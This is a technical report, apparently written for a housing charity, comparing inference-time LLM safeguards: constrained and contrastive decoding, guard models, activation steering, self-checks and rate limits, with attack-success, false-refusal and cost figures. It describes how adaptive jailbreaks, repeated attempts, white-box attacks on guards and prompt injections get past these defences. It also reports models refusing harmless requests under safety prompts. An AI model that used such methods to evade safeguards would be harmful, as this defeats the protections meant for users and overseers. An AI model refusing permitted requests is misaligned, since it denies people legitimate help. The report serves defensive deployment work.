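Ray (2026) found in *The Constraint Tax* that constraining a model's output can make it less accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When only the prompt described the format, 91.5% of the entries were correct. When the engine enforced the same format, only 48.0% were correct. Every entry was valid in both cases, so counting valid entries would not have revealed the drop. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

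The two studies disagree partly because Chavan's models mostly failed on format, which a mask can fix. In Ray's main tests, some questions needed arithmetic, and the strict schema left no room to write out the steps. That doesn't explain the calendar errors, since the entry had the same fields either way. The effect also depends on the model, since SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under Ray's constraint.

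Ray advises letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint afterwards. The router could write a few sentences about the message before choosing a label, and the software could discard those sentences unseen. The tenant would still see only one of the six results.

### What serving engines support

As of late 2026, hard constraints are a standard feature. vLLM accepts a fixed list of choices, a regular expression (a pattern for text such as dates), a JSON schema, a grammar, or a "structural tag" that applies a schema to marked parts of the output. FastDeploy's *Structured Outputs* lists the same five. Ray also ran schema constraints on SGLang, and llama.cpp has its own grammars. To constrain the router, the charity would add one line to each vLLM request, listing the six labels under "choice".

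The constraint can still fail to run. According to vLLM, it may be disabled with Qwen3 Coder models if the engine doesn't separate the model's reasoning from its answer. Version 0.12.0 also removed the older setting names, so scripts copied from an old tutorial need changing. Both are reasons for the charity's software to check every label itself, even when the constraint is switched on.

### Shifting the odds towards safer answers

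Soft constraints are meant for free text, where no list of valid answers exists. They rely on the start of a better answer often being among a model's less likely tokens. *Please refuse to answer me!* gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Its most likely first tokens were "I" (60.80%), "As" (20.69%), "It" (16.11%), "Kill" (0.87%) and "Sure" (0.41%). The start of a helpful answer was available but very unlikely. In a successful jailbreak, "Sure" is far ahead and "Sorry" is further down the list.

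Contrastive decoding changes this order by comparing two sets of scores. In ROSE, which Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, introduced, the engine runs the model once with a safe system prompt and once with a reverse prompt that encourages harmful answers. It then subtracts part of the second result from the first:

new score(v) = ℓ_safe(v) − α × ℓ_reverse(v)

Suppose a jailbreak gives "Sure" a score of 5 and "Sorry" a score of 4 under the safe prompt, so "Sure" is more likely. Under the reverse prompt, the scores are 6 and 2. With α at 0.5, the new scores are 5 − 3 = 2 for "Sure" and 4 − 1 = 3 for "Sorry", so the model now tends to refuse. A refusal is still not guaranteed, because both words have a nonzero probability.

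*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-CD, a method meant to reduce needless refusals. It compares the model's scores with and without a safety prompt, treats the difference as a tendency to refuse, and subtracts a multiple of it.

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with an "expert", a copy fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. For the first few tokens, it moves the original model's probabilities towards the expert's. Someone has to train that expert. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found no ready-made one for Qwen or Mistral and trained its own. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes such training as typical of this family of methods.

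| Method | Aim | What it runs | Prior training | Open to the charity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | Fewer harmful answers | The same model twice per token | None | Yes |
| Self-CD | Fewer needless refusals | The same model twice per token | None | Yes |
| SafeDecoding | Fewer harmful answers | The model and an expert, for the first few tokens | The expert | Only if someone has published an expert for its exact model |

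### How the soft methods compare in 2026

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Zhong and colleagues reported gains of up to 13.8% in safety scores on models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Shi and colleagues reported 20% fewer refusals with almost no loss of safety. Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding beat six other defences.

Newer comparisons are less favourable. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested ROSE and Self-CD against seven jailbreak methods and on two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

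| Model | Defence | Average attack success rate | Average false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.9% | 5.6% |
| | ROSE | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| | Self-CD | 45.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| | ROSE | 55.0% | 3.0% |
| | Self-CD | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 69.7% | 13.7% |
| | ROSE | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | Self-CD | 68.4% | 14.8% |

ROSE blocked most of the attacks on Llama but made little difference on Qwen. Self-CD hardly changed the false refusal rate it was designed to reduce. With AdaSteer, a steering method in the same comparison, only 8% to 14% of attacks succeeded.

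*Please refuse to answer me!* found that Self-CD did reduce needless refusals, but at a price. The paper also tested simpler rules and its own method, AdaCD, which decides token by token whether to strengthen or weaken the tendency to refuse. These are averages over three models:

| Rule | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always strengthen refusal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
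| Always weaken refusal | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Self-CD | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Pushing a model toward refusal or compliance by a fixed amount reduces one error and increases the other, as constant steering and stricter prompts do. AdaCD appears to avoid this trade-off without training, but it strengthens refusal only when the model's first choice matches the one it would make if told to refuse everything. A successful jailbreak makes "Sure" the first choice, so AdaCD would weaken refusal when the charity needed it most. The published test couldn't reveal this problem because the models refused about 99% of its harmful requests without AdaCD.

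SafeDecoding's training doesn't guarantee an advantage either. *SoK* (2026) tested nine jailbreak methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that, on average, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with SafeDecoding and 6.4% with Self-Reminder, the short safety text that did little for the weakest models in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital test.

The charity should therefore try a reminder first for its adviser. A reminder works on any engine and needs only one run of the model per token. vLLM's five options are all hard constraints, so using ROSE would require adding research code to the server, and ROSE runs the model twice per token. That could be worthwhile if the charity's model responds as Llama did, but the charity would have to measure both error rates to find out.

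## Do the safeguards hold when an attacker keeps trying?

Safeguards that act while the model runs make attacks fail more often, but they rarely stop someone who keeps rewording a request. In one test on a small open-weight model, the strongest combination of safeguards let through about 10% of harmful requests on a single attempt and nearly half within ten attempts.

### Why a fixed list of prompts overstates protection

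Most published attack success rates come from a fixed list of harmful prompts. The evaluator sends each prompt once without the safeguard and once with it, then compares the two success rates. But the prompts usually predate the safeguard, so they weren't designed to get past it. The test also ends at the first refusal, whereas a real attacker would reword the prompt and try again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For example, prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against delimiters on a fixed test set, but the adaptive attack succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than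 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These are worst-case results. The researchers assumed an attacker who had plenty of computing power and, in the attacks on filters, could see the filter's confidence score. The charity's hostile user probably has neither, so a test with a modest number of attempts is closer to the charity's situation.

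Persistence helps even an attacker who learns nothing from a refusal. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then over N attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But some goals are harder than others. If attempts succeed 20% of the time on half of the goals and never on the other half, the average for one attempt is still 10%, but ten attempts per goal achieve only 45% of the goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore distinguishes ASR@1, the attack success rate for one attempt, from ASR@N, the rate for N attempts. A deployer can't calculate ASR@N from ASR@1 without knowing how difficulty varies across goals.

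Retrying can work without any rewording, because the engine usually draws each token at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that when researchers sent the same requests repeatedly, checking only for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%, while having an AI judge evaluate the answers gave 50%. Careless scoring can mislead, but even the lower figure means that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse next time.

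### Ten attempts against two open models

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) is the closest test to the charity's position. It was published in November and covers only safeguards that need no training. The researchers used two small open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.

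The fixed test used one HarmBench prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, another small language model generated the attack prompts. After each attempt, it received the reply and a separate classifier's label of success or failure. It revised the prompt after a failure, and stopped at the first success or after ten attempts.

The layered defence has two parts. Input hardening puts the user's message between delimiters and adds a safety reminder after it. In the output check, the same model rereads its answer in a fresh context, and if it judges the answer harmful, the software replaces it with a refusal.

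The table gives attack success rates for one attempt and for up to ten. It also gives false refusal rates on XSTest's 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Qwen: one attempt | Qwen: up to ten | Qwen: false refusals | Llama: one attempt | Llama: up to ten | Llama: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
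| Delimiters | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

If ten people a day attacked the charity's assistant, and their success rates matched those against Qwen with the layered defence, about one would succeed with a single attempt each, and four or five would succeed with ten attempts each. The defence still helps, since seven would succeed without it, but an attacker could easily make more than ten attempts in an afternoon.

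The 45.0% is lower than the roughly 64% that the simple formula predicts for ten attempts with a 9.7% success rate each. The formula assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to elicit, but some were evidently much harder than others.

A fixed test can also lead an organization to choose the wrong safeguard. On Llama, the difference between the reminder and the delimiters was well within chance after one attempt, but over ten attempts the delimiters failed almost twice as often. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating part of its prompt as data, while a reminder that plainly states the model's safety duties gives the attacker less to argue against. The two safeguards remained about equal over repeated attempts on Qwen, so the Llama result doesn't show that reminders are better in general.

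Successful attacks were also specific to the model they targeted. Of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen, only 7% worked when the researchers replayed them once against Llama behind the same defence. Replaying old jailbreaks that worked on other models is therefore a poor test of whether a model can withstand an attacker who targets it directly.

To find out why retrying worked, the researchers ran the attacker on a sample of 100 harmful behaviours, hiding the model's replies and telling it only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defence on Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 41 behaviours, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. Without any defence, it succeeded on 70, 72 and 33 respectively. Most of the gain over the fixed test came from the extra attempts, so making refusals vaguer would probably help little.

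In the fixed test on Qwen, most of the layered defence's advantage over delimiters alone came from the output check. Delimiters alone allowed 20.3% of attacks, and adding the reminder reduced this only to 18.3%. Adding the output check as well reduced it to 9.7%. But the check relies on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own writing, which may be why the defence held up much better on Llama than on Qwen. On Llama, the layered defence allowed 11.7% of attacks, compared with 16.3% for the reminder alone, a gap that chance could explain.

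### What the extra protection cost harmless users

The layered defence roughly doubled false refusals on Qwen and tripled them on Llama. These figures come from XSTest, which is designed to provoke false refusals, so most of the charity's traffic would be affected less. But a tenant who asks how to get past her own lock might be refused as often as the test prompts were.

The output check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Most came from the input hardening, which also provided most of the protection in the fixed test. On Qwen, the hardening cut attack success by 15.7 percentage points, and the output check cut it by another 8.6. The study didn't test the output check alone, which would probably avoid many false refusals but could let more attacks through.

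Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare harmless users by defending only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful behaviours, which then reached the model with no defence. Those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that design. The researchers then dropped the classifier and defended every request.

Conditional steering has the same weakness because it also acts only on flagged requests. The charity can use a lightweight classifier to choose which messages get extra scrutiny, but it should keep the ordinary safeguards on all of them.

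### Why two layers don't multiply

On Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 60.3% of the behaviours against the reminder and 56.7% against the delimiters. Trying the two safeguards separately, the attacker succeeded against both on about 41% of the behaviours, because 73% of the successes against the delimiters were also successes against the reminder. Multiplying the two failure rates would give about 34%, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

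Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for such overlaps. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the failures:

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Multiplication is correct only when ρ is zero. The Qwen figures imply a ρ of about 0.3.

Part of the reason is that both safeguards depend on the model obeying an added instruction, and part is that some harmful answers are easier to get. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. They first ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and the two runs succeeded on many of the same behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62. No two safeguards' failures overlapped measurably more than that. Leaving aside pairs that included the guard model, how hard each behaviour was to elicit explained 71% of the association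 between safeguards' failures. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, it explained 34%.

The 41% for Qwen also doesn't measure how well the two safeguards work together. An attacker would need a single message that gets past both, which could be harder, but safeguards can also interfere with each other. The only way to know is to attack the assembled system, which Alotaibi and Ahmed did.

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Best single safeguard | Prediction from separate tests | Assembled system |
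|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe and safety prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven, including a guard model | 3% | 2% | 2% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better. None of the four pairs of safeguards that the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best single one, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. The guard model provided nearly all of the full set's protection.

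False refusals accumulated across the safeguards. Vicuna alone refused 8% of a set of harmless requests. The requests that each of the seven safeguards refused on its own add up to 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%. It also answered only two of the 400 harmless requests in a second set, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

Combining safeguards helps more when they work in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models that judged the actions each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

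The tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to these checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't designed for. Still, Yang's result suggests that pairing a guard model with ordinary software checks is better than adding a second guard. The charity's list of six permitted labels is a stronger software check than these rules.

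### Guard models when the attacker targets them

The 3% attack success rate for the guard model on Vicuna came from one kind of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attacker that rewrote its own prompts, the rate rose to 19%, although this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

In October, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger attack in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. The attacker had full access to each guard's weights and searched for text that would both evade the guard and make Llama-3-8B begin a harmful answer. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, first when the attack targeted only Llama and then when it also targeted the guard.

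| Guard | Attack on the main model only | Attack on the guard too |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

LADE, Lee and colleagues' own method, uses the probabilities that the main model gives to its possible first tokens instead of a separate guard model. The researchers think this made evasion harder because the attacker had to change those probabilities while still getting a harmful answer from the same model. Even so, LADE missed more than half of the prompts.

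The adaptive test used only 50 prompts and one main model, and it measured what the guards caught, not how many harmful answers the model then gave. But the drops in detection, from above 90% to almost nothing, are too large for the small sample to explain. It is realistic to assume that an attacker has full access to an open guard such as Llama Guard, since anyone can download it. An outsider may not know which guard the charity uses, though, and may lack the skill and patience to carry out the attack.

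Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, even when they combined several, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. The charity will probably face many more of these attackers than sophisticated ones.

### Steering, filters and prompts against prompt injection

Poisoned documents need a separate comparison, because the person who uploads one isn't the attacker. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested several defences on agents that read emails, web pages and other tool results. The paper's own method, also called CounterSteer, is a form of activation steering. For each model, Russinovich found a direction in the activations associated with following an injected instruction. The engine subtracts that direction from the activations at every token of a tool result as the model reads it, whether or not the text looks suspicious.

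The figures below are for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The fixed test had 180 cases. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker rewrote each injection for up to six rounds. "Useful work kept" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed, compared with the same agent without the defence.

| Defence | Injections that succeeded, fixed test | Injections that succeeded, adaptive test | Useful work kept |
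|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 42.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| Reminder | 27.3% | 47.3% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5% | 52.7% | 100% |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| Tool filter | 0% | Not tested | 10.9% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 90.6% |

The tool filter stopped every injection in the fixed test, but it left the agent able to do only about a tenth of its normal work. PIGuard was nearly as strict and reduced useful work by more than 40%. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but it gave little protection once the attacker adapted. Prompts gave even less protection in the fixed test. Only CounterSteer kept the attack success rate low in both tests with a modest loss of useful work.

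The results in the adaptive column also depend on the attacker. On another model, Qwen3-30B, PIGuard allowed 0.6% of injections in the fixed test and 36.0% in the adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could see the filter's confidence score, got past the same filter 71% of the time. CounterSteer's 17.5% may also rise when other people attack it with larger budgets. So far its inventor has run the tests of both CounterSteer and the rival methods.

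CounterSteer was good at stopping injections that tried to make the agent call the attacker's chosen tool, but much worse at stopping those that only changed a detail in an action the user wanted. A search over different wordings found one that worked in 3 of 18 cases of the first kind and 13 of 18 of the second. In the charity's work, the assistant might send the right form to an address given in the landlord's letter. Software that accepts only addresses from the case file would prevent this without relying on the model.

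Russinovich has published the directions and settings for five models, which removes much of the work that made steering impractical for the charity. If the charity's model is one of the five, CounterSteer may be worth a trial. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. The method also protects only text that the software has marked as a tool result, so it would not cover a letter that a tenant pastes into her message.

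The charity would also need to check the quality of its summaries, because reading tenants' letters requires the model to reason about steered text. When gpt-oss-20b had to do this, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points, and its score for following instructions fell by 15.2.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Much of an attacker's success comes from repeated attempts, so the charity can benefit from allowing fewer of them. A rate limit caps how many messages one account or internet address can send in a given period. Banning an account stops further attempts from it. Logging shows which accounts keep triggering the guard. None of these controls makes a single attempt less likely to succeed. But if each attempt has a 10% chance, cutting ten attempts to three lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 65% to 27%.

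The benefit of limiting attempts depends on how early attacks succeed. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, the attacker's first attempt succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts, to within seven points. Against the layered defence on Qwen, at least 28 of the 45 points therefore came from the second attempt or later. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that successes came earlier on closed models. With one attack method, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step and few came after the third, so a limit of five attempts would have made little difference.

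A low cap on all messages would also restrict tenants, who may need twenty messages to sort out one eviction. Capping flagged messages makes more sense. Suppose the software pauses an account after three flags in a day, and the guard catches 85% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, as in the earlier example. An attacker would reach the limit after three or four harmful messages on average. A tenant who sent ten harmless messages would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching it.

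Both figures are optimistic. If an attacker learned to evade the guard so that it caught only 22% of his messages, he would get about 14 attempts. False alarms also cluster, so a tenant describing a violent partner could trigger the guard three times in a row, and the charity should be especially careful not to lock her out. During a pause, the system should therefore pass the conversation to a caseworker, who can decide whether to ban the account.

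Bans work only if a new account is hard to get. The charity could require a phone number or a case reference, but some tenants in danger won't give one. Limits by internet address can restrict many people at once, because everyone in a hostel or library may share an address. A reasonable compromise is a looser limit for visitors without an account, with tighter limits on flagged messages.

The charity can count attempts by logging only the time, the account and the guard's verdict, so it doesn't have to keep every tenant's words. Keeping the text of flagged messages for a short time would also let staff learn from attacks that succeeded. Lee and colleagues added examples of one kind of missed attack to LADE without retraining anything. LADE then caught 93.5% of similar attacks, up from 42.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When the attacker adapted to the new version, LADE caught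 only 48%. The charity could do something similar by revising the written policy that its guard applies, but it would have to keep doing so.

Rate limits don't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere. He can download the charity's model, practise on his own computer for as long as he likes, and send the charity only the message that worked. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, prompts developed against the bare Vicuna model succeeded on it 76% of the time. The same prompts succeeded 68% of the time with a safety prompt added, but only 1% of the time with a guard model in place. This suggests that a guard can stop an attacker who has practised only on the main model. If he knows which guard the charity runs, he can practise on that too, so the charity has a good reason not to name it in public.

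## What do the safeguards cost to run?

Safeguards use little computer time but can use a great deal of staff time. In the charity's budget below, a small guard model adds less than 20 cents a month to the electricity bill, and staff spend an extra 76 hours a month checking its alarms. Safeguards also make people wait and block some tenants who ask harmless questions.

### Delay

In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) timed Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 512 harmful requests on a machine with four A6000 GPUs.

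| Safeguard | Average time per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 s | |
| Safety system prompt | 1.70 s | 6% |
| Energy Landscape Steering (the researchers' own method) | 1.65 s | 3% |
| Four other steering methods | 1.76–1.81 s | 10–13% |

A system prompt takes time because the model has to process its text. Steering adds very little arithmetic. Adding a vector to this model takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for the model itself, and the share is even smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the extra time therefore probably comes from the surrounding software and from any test that decides when to steer. The averages also depend on how much the model writes, so a method that shortens the answers looks faster.

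Guard models add a separate step. Stepanov and Smechov timed their Opir encoder guards and several generative guards on texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words.

| Guard | Type | Median delay | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge | Encoder | 9 ms | 499 |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | 26 ms | 51 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Generative | 91 ms | 65 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Generative | 98 ms | 62 |
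| WildGuard 7B | Generative | 243 ms | 29 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Generative | 309 ms | 24 |

By the Opir developers' own figures, only Opir-edge is at least ten times as fast as Nemotron, the strongest generative guard in their comparison, although they claim this for all their models. The largest Opir model is about four times as fast but processes fewer texts per second than Nemotron, which would matter to a large platform. The charity would hardly notice the difference in speed between any of these guards, because its main model takes several seconds to write an answer.

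Delays from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, 37.6 ms for its own small local guard, and 723 ms for SafeDecoding, which changes token probabilities as the model writes. Ponak and colleagues say that generative models take seconds per check, which fits guards that write out their reasoning better than guards that write a single label. According to its model page, OpenAI's reasoning guard *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has low, medium and high effort settings, so a deployer can trade some reasoning for speed.

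Running costs can also depend on the number of policies. According to ROOST, Shieldstral needs one query per policy, so checking six policies takes six runs. Zentropi says its own CoPE-B-S1 answers many questions in one pass, at a roughly constant cost for prompts of the same length.

Having a model check its own answer, as in Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence, requires a second call to the model. That call can be quick if the model writes only a verdict, but the software has to hold back the whole answer until the check finishes. Suppose the charity's model starts writing after half a second and produces 300 tokens at 30 per second. A check that takes one second would make the tenant wait 11.5 seconds for the first word, instead of half a second.

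### Memory on a shared GPU

The memory that a model's weights occupy is easy to estimate:

memory in GB ≈ parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Most models use two bytes of memory per parameter unless compressed. A 12-billion-parameter main model needs 24 GB, a 3-billion-parameter guard 6 GB, and a 100-million-parameter encoder 0.2 GB. The serving engine needs additional memory for conversations in progress.

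Suppose the charity runs everything on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. If the 3-billion-parameter guard takes 8 GB, including its working space, the memory left for conversations falls from 24 GB to 16 GB. The charity can spare that memory because its server writes few answers at once. If its 2,000 daily messages arrive over ten hours, one comes every 18 seconds. Each answer takes about ten seconds, so the server is writing 0.6 answers at a time on average.

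A charity with a smaller GPU could still run a guard. ROOST notes that Shieldstral can run on an ordinary processor when traffic is low.

### Harmless requests turned away

A system prompt costs almost nothing to run, but one that urges caution can make a model refuse many harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues measured how a safety prompt changed the share of requests that several models answered. Their harmless requests came from OKTest, a set designed to reveal needless refusals.

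| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after | General knowledge score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7%, 2.3% | 98.6%, 53.1% | 68.1%, 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3%, 5.6% | 95.0%, 70.0% | 72.8%, 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1%, 6.3% | 94.0%, 79.0% | 76.1%, 69.8% |

The prompt cut harmful answers by more than two-thirds on each model. It also made Llama refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, and all three models did worse on general knowledge. Ordinary housing questions would trigger fewer refusals than this test set. Still, a longer safety prompt adds only a tenth of a second, so the charity should consider its effect on the answers as well as the delay.

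### A monthly budget for the charity

The budget compares a prompt alone, a prompt with a small guard, and both of these with a self-check. All the prices and hours are invented, and a charity with different ones can replace them:

- The charity receives 2,000 messages a day for 30 days, 20 of them harmful each day.
- The server cost $9,000 and lasts three years. It draws 150 watts on average, and electricity costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour.
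- The GPU draws another 350 watts while it runs a safeguard. The guard takes 0.1 seconds per message and the self-check one second per answer.
- Staff time costs $30 an hour. Updates, tests and policy changes take two hours a month for the prompt, four more for the guard and two more for the self-check.
- The guard checks incoming messages only. As in the earlier example, it catches 85% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, which makes 76 alarms a day.
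- The self-check adds 11 alarms a day, ten of them false.
- A member of staff spends two minutes on each alarm, so one alarm a day takes an hour a month.

The software is free to download, and the budget leaves out the initial installation.

| | Prompt only | Prompt and guard | Prompt, guard and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and its normal electricity | $282 | $282 | $282 |
| Electricity for the guard and self-check | $0 | $0.18 | $1.93 |
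| Upkeep | $60 (2 hours) | $180 (6 hours) | $240 (8 hours) |
| Checking alarms | $0 | $2,280 (76 hours) | $2,610 (87 hours) |
| **Total per month** | **$342** | **$2,742** | **$3,134** |
| GPU memory for the guard | None | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Wait for the first word | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 11.6 s |
| Harmless messages flagged per day | None | 59 | 69 |

The last row leaves out refusals by the main model itself, which the prompt may increase.

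Staff time makes up about 90% of the cost of the second set-up, so a faster GPU would save almost nothing. The charity could cut the total to $762 by checking only ten alarms a day and relying on the notice to blocked users for the rest. But if a quarter of the 59 people wrongly blocked each day phoned a caseworker for ten minutes, the calls would take 74 hours a month, and much of the work would shift from reviewing alarms to answering calls.

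The self-check adds $392 a month, most of it for false alarms, and makes every tenant wait. The charity would do better to use it only for questions where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as questions about a court date.

Steering would mainly add upkeep, because the charity would have to search for a suitable layer again with each new model. Herbster and colleagues found that one can concentrate on the middle layers and use a small test set. Trying 30 layers at five strengths with 40 prompts each would produce 6,000 answers. Generating them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would occupy the charity's GPU for about 17 hours. The charity would then have to score the answers. Herbster and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter judge model spread across four GPUs, which the charity doesn't have.

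### Sending only doubtful cases to a larger guard

Ponak and colleagues' guide covers how to assess a guard's accuracy on the deployer's own policy, its cost at the deployer's scale, its speed, and how easily it adapts when the policy changes. It also covers when to pass cases from a small model to a larger one, and when a single model is the better choice. Passing on only some cases can work because, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *SafeRoute*, a small guard handles many inputs reliably and only a small fraction need the larger one.

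The simplest version uses two thresholds. The software could let through messages that score below 0.2, flag those above 0.8, and send the rest to the larger guard. If r is the share it sends on:

average delay = delay of small guard + r × delay of large guard

If a small guard checks every message in 0.1 seconds and sends the doubtful 5% to a reasoning guard that takes 3 seconds, the average delay is 0.25 seconds. The delay is 0.1 seconds for most messages and 3.1 seconds for the doubtful ones.

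Routing saves a large platform a lot of computing. The charity's GPU is idle for much of the day and could run the reasoning guard on all 2,000 messages in 100 minutes, so the charity would use routing mainly to spare tenants the three-second wait. If the larger guard took only 0.3 seconds and fitted in memory, running it alone on every message would be simpler.

A second guard can save the charity more by dismissing false alarms if the software sends it the flagged messages as well as the doubtful ones. In the earlier example, checking the flagged messages a second time reduced daily alarms from 76 to about 27. That would save 49 hours, or $1,470, a month.

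Memory is the main obstacle. A 20-billion-parameter guard compressed to half a byte per parameter needs 10 GB for its weights, which would leave about 6 GB for conversations and the guard's working space. The charity could instead use its main model to judge the doubtful messages, since that model is already loaded. The charity would have to test how well the model judges them, and a jailbreak written for the main model might also cause it to misjudge them.

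### Hosted moderation and its privacy cost

A hosted moderation service runs the guard on another company's computers. The table's prices and delays come from Wizwand's *Guardrail evaluation on Representative guardrail task ~1250 tokens*, a February 2026 listing of benchmark results. The listing gives no currency, but the prices are presumably in dollars. The last column shows what the charity would pay at these prices for its 60,000 incoming messages a month.

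| Model or service | Price per 1,000 checks | Delay | Monthly cost for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna-2 | $0.01 | 150 ms | $0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.75 | 2,800 ms | $45 |
| Azure Content Safety | $1.65 | 312 ms | $99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $8.20 | 6,700 ms | $492 |

These estimates are rough because prices change quickly and most tenants' messages are much shorter than 1,250 tokens. Azure's service would cost about as much as the four hours of upkeep the charity budgeted for its own guard. A hosted service would reduce the cost of checking alarms only if it raised fewer false ones.

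Privacy is a stronger reason for the charity to run its own guard. Ahmed and colleagues point out that hosted moderation sends users' prompts to a third party, which may break regulations or data policies in fields such as healthcare and legal services. The charity bought its own server to keep tenants' messages private, but a hosted guard would receive every one of them. Ahmed and colleagues also put the added network delay at 100 to 300 ms. The charity would have to decide whether its assistant should stop or continue unguarded when the service was down.

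### What the charity forgoes by not training

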